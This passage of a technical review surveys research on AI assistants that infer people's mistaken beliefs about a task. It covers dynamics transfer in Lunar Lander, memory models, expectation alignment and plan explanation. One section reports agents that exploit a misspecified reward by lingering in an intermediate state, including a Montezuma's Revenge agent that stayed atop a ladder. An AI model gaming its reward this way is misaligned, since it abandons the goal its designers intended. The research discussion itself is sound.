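a = argmin KL(T_φ(· | s, aᴴ) ‖ T(· | s, a)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second distribution predicts outcomes drawn from the first and is zero when the two are identical. Reddy and colleagues call this procedure *internal-to-real dynamics transfer*. When the person with reversed switches presses the right-hand one, the AI presses the left.

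The AI can also use the learned model in inverse reinforcement learning, in place of the real dynamics in the formula for her choices. It then infers a reward function, which it can optimise under the real dynamics. This method is more ambitious than the transfer rule because it allows that her goal may lie many steps ahead, whereas the transfer rule assumes she wants the next state she expects.

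### Tests on simulated users

The experimenters set the simulated users' beliefs so that they could check the algorithm's answers. In one simulation, a user moved towards a target on a 7 × 7 grid with four direction keys, but was wrong about which key did what. Any of the 49 squares could be the target, and the algorithm saw 1,000 demonstrations for each training task. It recovered the user's beliefs accurately when she mixed up the keys in the same way everywhere, and did better with more training tasks. Inference was much harder when the mix-up varied across the grid, so that "left" might mean down in one half and right in the other. The action-intent prior could help when the mix-up was uniform, but had mixed effects when it varied.

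In another simulation, the user steered a point towards a target in a continuous space. Her keys controlled acceleration, but she believed that they controlled velocity and that there was no inertia, so she kept oscillating around the target or flying out of bounds. The algorithm recovered both false beliefs. With internal-to-real transfer, she tended to move directly to the target.

Reddy and colleagues used the grid again to test reward learning. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user knew the real effect of each key, failed to learn her reward. The same algorithm succeeded when it used an internal model learned beforehand on tasks with known rewards. A third algorithm, which tried to learn the reward and the internal model together without those tasks, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The researchers connect this weak result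 to theoretical work on why it is hard to separate a person's goals from her errors. They report that their own algorithm for learning the internal model can in principle run without known rewards, but that this usually makes the model too hard to learn.

The inference therefore depends heavily on the known tasks. These are easy to arrange in a game, where the experimenter can tell the player where to land, but harder to find in ordinary life. The person must also have the same beliefs in the new task as she had in training.

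### The Lunar Lander study

Twelve people (average age 24) then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task with a known reward. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between people.

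To estimate the players' beliefs, Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters and looked for the ones under which the players' choices made the most sense. The game's speed mattered far more than the other parameters. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did, and so as if its forces were weaker. They also crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity.

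Assistance raised the success rate and lowered the crash rate. The appendix gives F(1,11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, with p < 0.0001 for both. For 12 people and two conditions, these values imply that the average change was about three times the standard deviation of the change between individuals. Players also switched between actions far more often, 84 times a minute instead of 18, and this helped them keep the craft stable. They rated their experience from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

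| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The first two rows fit the theory well. Without assistance, players thought the game responded to their key presses but didn't do what they intended. With assistance, their agreement that the game carried out their actions did not fall, even though the AI was changing their inputs. The last row shows that assisted players still crashed often.

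The study is weaker evidence about what the players believed. Nobody knows a real person's internal model, so Reddy and colleagues could not check the one they had learned. They took the success of the assistance as a sign that the learned model was accurate. But a player who understood the physics perfectly and reacted slowly might also play as if the game were slower, and the assistance would help her too because it cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model to save effort. The study did not compare their assistant with one that merely slowed the craft.

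Each player's assistant used a model trained on the pooled play of earlier participants rather than that player's own, though a later check found that the player's own data led to the same model. The study supports the claim that beginners share a bias in this game, but it does not test whether the method can distinguish between people with different beliefs.

The errors might also lie in perception. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) distinguishes a wrong model of what actions do from a wrong model of how observations relate to the current state. Reddy conjectured that players of a Lunar Lander variant land at unsafe angles because they underestimate the craft's tilt. An assistant learned each player's distortion and exaggerated the tilt indicator to cancel it, so that players would judge the tilt more accurately. The 12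 players kept the craft more level with this help than without it (p < 0.05), but Reddy cautions that the study could not show whether more accurate beliefs caused the improvement. An algorithm that allows for only one kind of error will attribute every mistake to it. If it considers only errors about what actions do, it could infer that a player who misjudges the tilt misunderstands the thrusters, and the assistant would then correct for the wrong error.

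### Earlier methods and Inverse Rational Control

Several earlier methods inferred people's beliefs from their actions. In 2013, Golub and colleagues estimated the internal models of people controlling a device through a brain–machine interface, for tasks with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. Rafferty and colleagues (2015) inferred students' misconceptions in settings such as educational games and used them to generate personalized hints, but their algorithm could only choose from a fixed list of misconceptions. Herman and colleagues (2016) estimated rewards and dynamics together. Their equations include the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics, but their algorithm sets those beliefs equal to the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues cite Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016) among the models that explain errors by specific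 biases in planning.

Neuroscientists face a related problem when they study animals whose assumptions about an experiment are wrong. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, infer an animal's beliefs and rewards together when the animal cannot fully see its world. They tested the method on a simulated forager with two boxes where food appeared and disappeared at random. A colour on each box gave an unreliable clue to whether it held food. The forager lost 0.3 units of reward for opening a box and 0.2 for each step between locations. Food appeared in the boxes with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10 per time step, but the forager planned as if these were 0.20 and 0.15. It was also wrong about how fast food disappeared and how reliable the colours were.

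From 5,000 time steps of behaviour, the algorithm recovered parameters close to the forager's own, and its estimates of the forager's changing beliefs correlated strongly with the true ones. The remaining errors offset each other. The fitted model was too optimistic about food, which should have made it open boxes more often, but it also overestimated the penalty for opening them. A second simulated forager built from these slightly wrong parameters chose actions, moved and waited much as the original did. Wu and colleagues expect more data to shrink the errors, but the example shows that a mistake about someone's beliefs can go unnoticed when a mistake about her rewards offsets it. The Lunar Lander study used known tasks to avoid this problem.

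*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to continuous worlds. A neural network first learns how an optimal agent would behave under a range of beliefs and rewards. The algorithm then searches for the combination of beliefs and rewards that makes the observed actions most likely.

### Beliefs distorted by memory

A fitted internal model describes a false belief but doesn't explain its cause. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models one cause, faulty memory. The modelled human understands the dynamics perfectly but forgets or misremembers what she has seen, like someone who looks for a mislaid phone in rooms where it could not be.

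At each step t, she makes an observation oₜ and adds it to a memory h̃ₜ of past observations and actions. Then the memory changes at random:

h̃ₜ ~ f_λ(h̃ₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁).

The parameter λ describes how bad her memory is. She applies Bayes' rule to what she remembers and chooses actions by a Boltzmann rule, with values that account for her own forgetfulness. Because old memories can change, she can't just update her last belief. If she forgets at step 20 what she saw at step 5, everything she inferred from it changes too, so the model recomputes her belief from the entire remembered history.

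The AI sees her observations and actions but not her memory. It has to estimate λ, which stays fixed, and h̃, which keeps changing. Exact calculation soon becomes impossible, since the number of possible memories explodes with time. Zhu and colleagues use a *nested particle filter*, which keeps a set of candidate values of λ and, for each one, a set of imagined memories. After every action, the filter performs four steps:

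1. It adds the newest observation to each imagined memory and lets the memory decay at that candidate's rate.
2. It computes the belief that a person with this memory would hold.
3. It looks up how likely such a person would be to take the action that the AI has just seen.
4. It gives more weight to the memories, and to the values of λ, that made the action likely.

The look-up in step 3 is fast because the researchers compute the best behaviour for each value of λ in advance.

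They tested the method in a simulated T-shaped maze. The user starts in a corridor and can look at an object in a room at the bottom. She earns a reward if she walks to the matching object at the top, and the reward shrinks with time. At each step, every remembered sighting of the object disappears with probability λ. With λ = 0, she looks once and goes straight to the right place. With λ = 0.4, she looks several times first, because after three rounds of decay a single sighting survives with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22, whereas at least one of three sightings survives with probability 0.52. With λ = 0.7, she goes back to check again, and with λ = 1, she guesses without looking. An observer who assumed a perfect memory would find much of this behaviour irrational.

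The filter estimated λ from up to 100 steps of behaviour. The users' true values ranged from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1. For one user with λ = 0.4, 0.6 at first seemed nearly as plausible because the two values lead to similar actions, but the estimate settled on the right value with more evidence. Across all values, the average error fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps and ended at about 0.009. The estimates converged more slowly and had a higher final error when the users chose very randomly.

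An AI assistant then used these estimates to decide how to help. It had access to the goal's location and could do nothing, remind the user of something she had seen, or tell her what to do, which carried a higher penalty. It learned to leave users with λ up to 0.3 mostly alone. It gave more reminders and advice to users with λ between 0.4 and 0.8, usually just before the turn at the top of the maze. For users with λ of 0.9 or more, it relied more on direct advice because they would forget a reminder at once.

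These experiments show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. All the users were simulated, and they forgot in exactly the way the filter assumed. They also always believed reminders, and they followed advice whenever they were uncertain enough. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for real people and that they assume both the user and the AI know the true dynamics. The filter is also given the user's goal, so the experiments test whether an AI can infer a belief when it knows the goal, not whether it can infer both.

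Modelling the cause of the human's mistaken beliefs, rather than assuming a fixed internal model, lets the AI predict when a belief is about to go wrong. A reminder at that moment may be all the help the human needs.

### When the whole plan rests on a false belief

Internal-to-real transfer corrects one action at a time. This works for a player who misjudges a thruster, because the mistake affects what each key press immediately does compared with what the player expects. It doesn't help a person whose actions all work as she expects but who is heading for the wrong place.

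Suppose she is in the middle of a corridor and wants to leave the building. She thinks the door at the left end leads outside, but it opens onto a cupboard, and the real exit is at the right end. As she walks left, each step takes her to the state she expects, so the divergence for her own action is zero and the AI lets her continue. It finds a discrepancy only when she opens the door. She then expects to be outside, but that outcome has probability zero under every action actually available there. The divergence is therefore infinite for all of them, and the rule cannot rank them.

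The action-intent prior can't represent her belief about the door, because it allows her to expect only outcomes that some action in her current state could really bring about.

Inferring her reward function is the longer route, but it can solve the problem. An AI that knows about her mistake can infer from her first steps that she wants to go outside, and plan a path to the right. But to do this it must already have learned what she believes about the door, and it must be willing to act against the direction she is visibly steering. If she wanted something from the cupboard, the AI would lead her away from it. Matching the next state is more cautious, because it keeps the AI close to her own plan, but the AI then follows that plan into the cupboard. The harm from a mistaken inference depends on how wrong the AI's model of her is, and sensitivity theorems try to bound that harm.

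When the false belief is about where things are, the AI may be able to infer it from what the person has had a chance to see, without knowing her goal. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that passively monitors a person in a household and estimates her beliefs about the house. In one simulated scenario, the robot's estimate matched her beliefs substantially better than her beliefs matched the house. More than a third of the error in the estimate came from the robot's own mistakes about the house. The experiment assumed that she perceives everything in view and identifies objects exactly as the robot does, which makes her beliefs easier to reconstruct than a real person's would be.

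### A person who learns and an AI that may be wrong

Reddy and colleagues assume that the internal model stays the same, which they consider reasonable for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it unintuitive. But people learn, and a correction that used to help can then do harm. In the room with two switches, suppose the person learns which switch is which, but the AI still believes she has them reversed. She now presses the left-hand switch to get the safe state, and the AI "corrects" this to the right-hand one. With β = 2, her chance of getting the safe state is 0.12, compared with 0.88 without help.

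The assistance affects what she learns. A lander that responds as she expects gives her no reason to revise her beliefs, so she may be no better at flying without help. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) instead model how people learn, and include the person's internal model in the state that the robot tries to influence. In their user study, a robotic arm taught participants to operate it better. *AToM* (2025), a paper on predicting how people move around robots, argues that no true human model exists. It criticises an earlier model of a robot operator for assuming a true value that the operator's beliefs should approach.

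Another limit is the size of the internal model. The value functions in inverse soft Q-learning can be large neural networks, but the authors report that the internal models had at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks, and that larger ones would need better ways to choose among the many models that fit. Seven parameters may be enough to describe a person's beliefs about thrusters, but her beliefs about a company, a disease or a computer network would need many more, and each additional parameter adds another way for the algorithm to fit her choices with the wrong model.

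The method also assumes that the AI's own model of the dynamics is correct. Suppose the AI, rather than the person, has the switches reversed. During training, it asks for the safe state and sees her press the left-hand switch, which it believes to be the unsafe one. It concludes that she is confused. From then on, whenever she presses the left-hand switch, the AI presses the right-hand one and delivers the opposite of what she wanted. The AI can't discover its mistake from her presses, because they are exactly what it expects from a confused person. It would have to check which state each switch produces.

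## Serving the outcome the human expects

A false belief can distort what a person asks for as easily as what she does. On the third view of different world models, a person who gives an AI a goal or a reward function is choosing a means to the outcomes she wants. She picks the instruction that would produce them if the world worked as she thinks it does. The AI should therefore use its own model to pursue those outcomes, rather than the goal or reward function she gave it.

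*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) illustrates this with a household robot. The user asks for a cup of tea and tells the robot to fetch the ladder, climb up to the good tea leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow this plan. If it took the request for tea literally, it would use poor leaves that are closer to hand. But it can simulate the plan in the user's model, see that she expects tea made from good leaves, and look for another way to make it.

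### From expectations to rewards

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, extend the idea to Markov decision processes, where the user specifies a reward function. They call everything in the process except the reward the *domain*. The robot's domain is Dᴿ = ⟨S, Aᴿ, Tᴿ, γᴿ, s₀⟩. The human's beliefs about the robot and its surroundings form a second domain, Dᴴ = ⟨S, Aᴴ, Tᴴ, γᴴ, s₀⟩. The two domains share the states S and the starting state s₀, but may differ in the actions A, dynamics T and discount factor γ.

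An expectation is a limit on how often the robot visits certain states. The *occupancy frequency* x(s) of a policy is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying it by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Each expectation has the form ⟨Sₑ, O, k⟩, where Sₑ is a set of states, O is one of the relations <, >, ≤, ≥ and =, and k is a number between 0 and 1. For example, ⟨{lava}, =, 0⟩ means that the robot must never enter the lava, and ⟨{exit}, >, 0⟩ means that it must have some chance of reaching the exit. The *expectation set* Eᴴ is the set of all the human's expectations. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't claim that people think in such numbers. They also don't think people could simply write out the set, since it may be very long and people leave out states that they consider impossible.

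Three definitions link expectations to rewards:

- A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy that the human thinks the robot might choose under it meets all her expectations in Dᴴ.
- A human-sufficient reward function is *misspecified* if some policy that is optimal for it in Dᴿ fails at least one expectation there.
- A policy is *expectation-aligned* if it meets all her expectations in Dᴿ.

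Even a careful user can misspecify a reward, because she writes one that would produce the behaviour she wants if the world were as she believes it to be. The robot must find an expectation-aligned policy or recognise that none exists.

### When no reward function works in both models

Mechergui and Sreedharan's main theorem is that for some Dᴴ, Dᴿ and Eᴴ, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. Their proof uses the room with two switches. A reward that makes the robot press the "safe" switch in the human's model also makes it press that switch in the real room, where it is the unsafe one. The proof needs the extra assumption that the end states carry no reward. If the human could put a reward of 1 on the safe state, the robot would reach that state in both models.

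Another example avoids the gap. Suppose a researcher wants a machine to assign a volunteer to a drug or a placebo at random, so she expects both outcomes to be possible. She believes that button a assigns the volunteer at random with equal odds and that button b always assigns the drug. In fact, button b is the random one, and button a always assigns the placebo. Let R(a) and R(b) be the rewards for pressing each button, and let V(drug) and V(placebo) be the total rewards after each assignment, which are the same in both models. For the robot to press a in her model, she needs

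R(a) + γ[V(drug) + V(placebo)]/2 > R(b) + γV(drug),

which simplifies to R(a) − R(b) > γ[V(drug) − V(placebo)]/2. For the robot to press b in the real world, the reward function has to satisfy

R(b) + γ[V(drug) + V(placebo)]/2 > R(a) + γV(placebo),

which simplifies to R(a) − R(b) < γ[V(drug) − V(placebo)]/2. No reward function can satisfy both conditions, whichever states and actions it rewards. Yet an expectation-aligned policy exists, which is to press b.

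Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it no longer makes sense to speak of one true reward function. The user considers the reward she wrote to be the true one, and she would reject any reward that works in the robot's model because it fails in her own. This is a problem for any method that infers a single reward function and then optimises it under different dynamics.

But the theorem shows only that such cases exist, and they depend on how the model describes the world. If the state also recorded whether the machine had made the assignment at random, a reward of 1 for a random assignment would work in both models. A defender of true rewards can therefore say that the researcher has a true reward but the model lacks the terms to express it. Expectation sets are useful when those terms are missing, because they can constrain how likely an outcome is, whereas a reward function can only give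 each outcome a value.

### Working back from the reward

The same paper gives an algorithm for a simple class of problems. It assumes that the AI knows Dᴴ, the human expects the AI to follow some optimal policy, and her only expectations concern *forbidden states*, with x(s) = 0, and *goal states*, with x(s) > 0. If her reward is human-sufficient, every policy optimal in her model avoids all the forbidden states and visits all the goal states. The candidates for forbidden states are therefore the states that no optimal policy visits, and the candidates for goal states are those that every optimal policy visits.

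The size of the rewards would be a worse guide. People often reward steps towards a goal, and they don't bother to reward or penalise states they think the robot is bound to reach or can't reach.

The algorithm finds the candidates by linear programming, which means maximising a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints. The variables x(s, a) say how often a policy takes action a in state s. Ordinary planning in the human's model maximises Σ x(s, a)R(s, a), subject to

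Σₐ x(s, a) = δ(s, s₀) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) Tᴴ(s | s′, a′)

for every state s. The term δ(s, s₀) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others, so the constraint means that the robot can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere. The maximum is V*, the value of an optimal policy. The algorithm then runs two tests on each state sᵢ. Both require the policy's total reward to equal V*, which rules out everything but optimal policies.

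1. The first test adds a bonus for visiting sᵢ. If the best solution still never visits it, sᵢ is a candidate forbidden state.
2. The second test bans visits to sᵢ. If no solution remains, sᵢ is a candidate goal state.

Next, the robot uses its own dynamics Tᴿ to look for a policy that visits every candidate goal and no candidate forbidden state. Each candidate has a variable d ≥ 0 that measures how far the policy falls short, and the program minimises the sum of these variables. The published constraint for goals is x(s) + d ≥ 0, which every policy meets, so an implementation needs to replace the zero with a small positive number. If every d is zero, the policy is expectation-aligned. Otherwise, the robot asks the user whether it really needs to visit or avoid the states where d is positive. It makes a candidate a firm constraint if the user says yes and removes it if the user says no. The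 robot repeats this until it finds a policy, learns that none exists, or runs out of states to ask about.

The procedure can handle the corridor example, in which a person mistakes a cupboard door for the exit. She wants a robot to take a parcel outside. She thinks the left-hand door leads outside and the right-hand one to the cupboard, so she rewards the robot for going through the left-hand door. A robot that maximised this reward would put the parcel in the cupboard. In her model, every optimal policy visits the left end of the corridor and then the outside, and none visits the right end or the cupboard. In the real corridor, the robot can't get outside without visiting the right end, so it asks her whether it must avoid that end. Once she says it doesn't have to, it can deliver the parcel. It will still visit the left end first, because that remains a candidate goal and the robot has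 had no reason to ask about it.

### Results on grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, with four grid sizes each and five random versions of each size. The robot had to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen states. The human's model was slightly wrong in a different way in each domain. A program answered the robot's questions from the true list of expectations. The averages for the largest grids were:

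| Domain | What the human is wrong about | Grid | Questions | Seconds | Expectations the baseline violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | a movable walkway she doesn't know of | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | the obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four Rooms | which doors the robot can use | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | where the different terrains are | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
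| Maze | which paths are open | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.3 across all grid sizes, far fewer than the number of states. The policies the method finds violate no expectations, but this follows from assuming that the robot knows the human's model and gets true answers.

Minimax-regret querying, an earlier method that asks users about possible side effects, solved none of the problems within the 30-minute limit. It has to compute a set of policies that grows exponentially, and the experimenters had marked every feature of the world as one the user might care about.

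The baseline in the last column is a simplified version of inverse reward design. In the original method, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward as evidence about the designer's true reward. They assume that a designer whose true reward has weights w* states the weights w̃ with probability

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃]),

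where M̃ is the training environment she had in mind. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work out which true rewards are plausible, and avoids risks where they disagree. In one example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. A penalty for lava would have changed nothing in training, so the robot can't tell whether she would want one, and it steers around the lava to be safe.

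The simplified baseline leaves out the original method's uncertainty and caution. It gives every candidate goal a high reward and every candidate forbidden state a negative one, then maximises the total without asking anything. Its violations show that treating every candidate as a real goal or prohibition works badly, but they provide little evidence about the original method. That method could even use Dᴴ as its training environment. In the corridor, it would then allow for the possibility that the user might value being outside rather than using the left-hand door, if its possible rewards included one for being outside.

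### Means that look like ends

The outcome a person expects may matter to her only because she thinks it will lead to something else. Suppose a woman asks a robot for a cough syrup that she believes will cure her. The syrup does nothing, but the tablets beside it would work. If the robot's model includes her recovery, then recovery is a candidate goal too, and the robot has a reason to bring the tablets. But if the model ends when she takes the syrup, the robot can meet every expectation in the model by bringing the syrup, even though it won't cure her.

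*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly an AI can perform when this confusion enters its reward function. In the paper's example, a system starts in a common state worth 0. Each time it tries to move on, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state worth −1. From there it can stay indefinitely or move on to a goal state worth M, after which it returns to the common state. If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a system that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average. Suppose the AI has learned a reward function that is correct except that it values the intermediate state at 5. Under this function, staying there earns 5 per step, while always moving on earns about 1.03. The AI therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

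Their theorem covers any fixed degree of confusion between a state's own reward and the value of what it leads to. Even slight confusion leaves the AI with the worst average if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They also prove that a common way of learning rewards from people's comparisons can cause the problem, because people favour states they think will lead to good things. They cite an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in which an AI trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

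Expectation alignment gives some protection against this failure because it requires the AI to visit a state rather than collect reward there. In the three-state example, all three states would be candidate goals, so an AI that stayed at the intermediate one forever would fail to meet an expectation. The protection is weak if the expectation is only x(s) > 0, because the AI could meet it by moving on once in a million steps. The framework allows stricter thresholds, but the algorithm doesn't use them.

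Another reply is to learn separately what people want and what they think will follow. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that a person judges a short stretch of behaviour by the score

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T),

where V is her own estimate, right or wrong, of the reward still to come. Suppose she wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that if it leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right, near the treasure. She will prefer to see it move left. A method that assumes her beliefs are correct would infer a large reward on the left, whereas this one can attribute her preference to V. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, any r and V that fit all her preferences between such stretches include an r that correctly represents her goals. One axiom is that a single reward function expresses her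 preferences over all possible futures. The researcher who wants a random assignment breaks this axiom, unless the state records how the machine made its choice.

### When the AI is unsure of the human's model

The algorithm depends heavily on knowing Dᴴ. In the corridor example, suppose the robot wrongly assumes that the woman knows what is behind each door. It then infers from her reward that she expects the parcel to end up in the cupboard. It can meet that expectation without conflict, so it puts the parcel there without asking. An appendix to *Expectation Alignment* allows for people who plan imperfectly. It treats a state as a possible goal if some sufficiently good policy visits it, and as possibly forbidden if some such policy avoids it. This guards against errors in people's planning, but not against errors in the AI's model of their beliefs.

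Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest the AI could learn the human's model from her behaviour, as the methods for inferring mistaken beliefs do. Sreedharan later worked on a version that needs only a set of possible models. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tourist who asks the way to an art museum. She doesn't know about the metro and thinks any route will cross the river and pass through the city centre, so she never says she wants to see them. In her model, these places are *bottlenecks*, states that every route to the goal passes through. The AI collects the bottlenecks from all the models she might have, treats them as possible unstated goals, and chooses questions that will identify her actual goals with the fewest queries on average.

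In simulations with up to 20 candidate models, the AI asked 2.0 to 3.3 questions on 4 × 4 grids with this method, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for the Query-All baseline. On 8 × 8 grids, it averaged 3.2, compared with 11.6 for the baseline in three of the four domains, but preparing the questions took over five minutes. If the AI knows nothing about the human's model and considers every possible set of dynamics, almost any state could be a bottleneck in one of them, so it has much more to ask about.

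### Whether people can answer the questions

Asking a user whether she has told the robot everything is unlikely to help. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that a person who wants tea would never think to mention that it should contain water. Tulli and colleagues reply that people can recognise a state they want even if they could not have listed it beforehand. That seems reasonable for a tourist who is asked about the river, but neither group tested the claim on real users.

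The AI also has to think of asking the human what she wants. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave language models a planning problem, the human's mistaken model and the plan she expected. The researchers hid some of her goals and asked the language models for the full list. None asked a question first, but the prompt had told them to give an answer. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the best of the mid-sized open models tested, found exactly the hidden goals in 15 to 56 per cent of problems, depending on the domain. When the researchers told the models to ask questions, accuracy improved greatly in some domains. Another language model played the user and answered from the list of true goals, so the experiment did not test users whose false beliefs affect their answers.

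Such users are the hard case. Suppose the woman with the cough can take only one medicine, and the robot asks whether she really needs the syrup. She says yes, because she thinks it will cure her, and she also says she needs to recover. The robot treats both answers as firm constraints and concludes that no policy can satisfy her, although the tablets would. She would probably have answered differently if the robot had first told her that the syrup doesn't work.

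## Correcting the human's model

On the fourth view of different world models, the AI should tell the woman who insists on the cough syrup that it doesn't work. The AI should use an explanation, a correction or a better display to make her model match its own, and then leave the choice to her.

An AI that corrects the human's beliefs doesn't need to work out exactly what she wants, because she can apply the corrected belief to whatever goal she has. The correction can also help her after the task ends, whereas a player may fly no better alone after an AI has silently fixed her key presses. But the AI still has to know what she believes and be right where she is wrong, and she has to believe the correction.

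### The smallest explanation that justifies a plan

The best-known version of this idea comes from research on automated planning. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, write a planning problem as M = ⟨D, I, G⟩. I is the starting situation, G is the goal, and D lists the facts that can hold and the available actions, each with a cost, preconditions and effects. The robot plans in its own model, Mᴿ, and the human judges the plan in hers, Mᴴ. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M (infinite if the plan fails there), and C*(M) is the cost of the best plan in M. The robot's plan π* needs explaining when

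C(π*, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ), but C(π*, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ).

*Model reconciliation* means explaining a plan by giving the human a set of changes to Mᴴ, each of which makes one detail match Mᴿ, so that the plan makes sense in her updated model. An explanation is *complete* if it makes π* optimal in that model. The smallest complete explanation is a *minimally complete explanation*.

In the paper's example, a mobile robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another place. Fetch may topple if it drives with its arm out or its torso raised. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot's plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The human thinks that Fetch can simply pick up the block, drive and put it down. She knows that a separate "crouch" action lowers the torso, but she is missing three facts:

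- A: Fetch can move only with its arm tucked.
- B: Fetch can move only with its torso lowered.
- C: Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

If every action costs 1, we can work out how the plan looks to her after she learns any combination of these facts:

| Facts she learns | What she thinks Fetch must do before moving | Steps in her best plan | Is the robot's plan optimal in her model? |
|---|---|---|---|
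| none | nothing | 3 | no |
| A | tuck | 4 | yes |
| B | crouch | 4 | no |
| C | nothing | 3 | no |
| A and B | tuck and crouch | 5 | no |
| A and C | tuck | 4 | yes |
| B and C | tuck or crouch | 4 | yes |
| A, B and C | tuck | 4 | yes |

Fact A alone is the minimally complete explanation, but the plan stops making sense to her if she later learns B without C. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a *minimally monotonic explanation*, the smallest one that keeps the plan optimal whatever else she learns about the robot's model. In this example, either A and C or B and C would work, and the paper gives B and C.

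The two pairs are not equally useful to her. After hearing B and C, she accepts the robot's plan but thinks that crouching would have worked just as well. If she then drove the robot herself, she might make it crouch and set off with its arm still out. So an explanation can justify the AI's plan and still leave her unable to make a safe plan herself. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users place different values on explanations that are equivalent in theory.

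Finding the smallest explanation can take a long time. The algorithm starts from the human's model, tries single changes and then larger sets of changes, and checks whether the plan is optimal in each resulting model. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three details and nearly two hours when they differed in ten. The algorithm assumes that the robot knows Mᴴ and that the human can plan as well as the robot.

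People do not always aim for the smallest explanation. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked participants to justify routes through a disaster site to a teammate with an outdated map. Twelve participants received no further instruction, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. Another 10 had to use as little information as possible and mostly gave minimally complete explanations. The researchers suggest that full lists were popular because the maps differed in only a few places and nobody was short of time. Many participants also added notes in their own words, and participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

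### Letting the human correct the robot

Outside planning puzzles, the robot rarely has a copy of the human's model, and its own model may be the wrong one. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems for a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm that helps people with severe motor impairments.

When a user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model infers the user's assumptions from the question and compares them with the robot's records. The comparison separates five cases: the robot has no record of this kind of object, doesn't currently see the object, never learned the action, must do something else first, or can already do what the user wants, in which case there is no disagreement.

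If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can tell it that the drawer is closed, and the robot changes its record. If the robot has failed to see a mug, it can suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view. This is a sensible way to correct errors of perception, but a mistaken user could overwrite a correct record just as easily.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object, but only 79 per cent of the failures caused by an unmet condition. Its suggestions for recovery were right 78 per cent of the time. Some errors came from the robot's labels. The database listed a kitchen cabinet under its Ikea product name, and the language model sometimes mistook it for an Ikea bag. Adding a short glossary raised the score for unmet conditions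 from 79 to 92 per cent. A model that saw only the camera image, without the robot's records, did considerably worse in every test. The researchers have not yet run a user study, so they don't know whether the explanations help users.

### Changing what the person sees

Some people know that their information is faulty and still can't correct for it. In one experiment, players steered a car in a video game whose picture kept freezing for a quarter of a second. They steered as if the picture were current even though they could clearly tell it was delayed, so explaining the delay would have given them no new information.

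Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, changed the picture instead. Their assistant forms its own belief b(s) about the current state s. It also has a model b̂ᴴ of how the person turns what she sees into beliefs. It then shows her the observation õ that should bring her belief closest to its own:

õ = argmin KL(b(s) ‖ b̂ᴴ(s | õ)).

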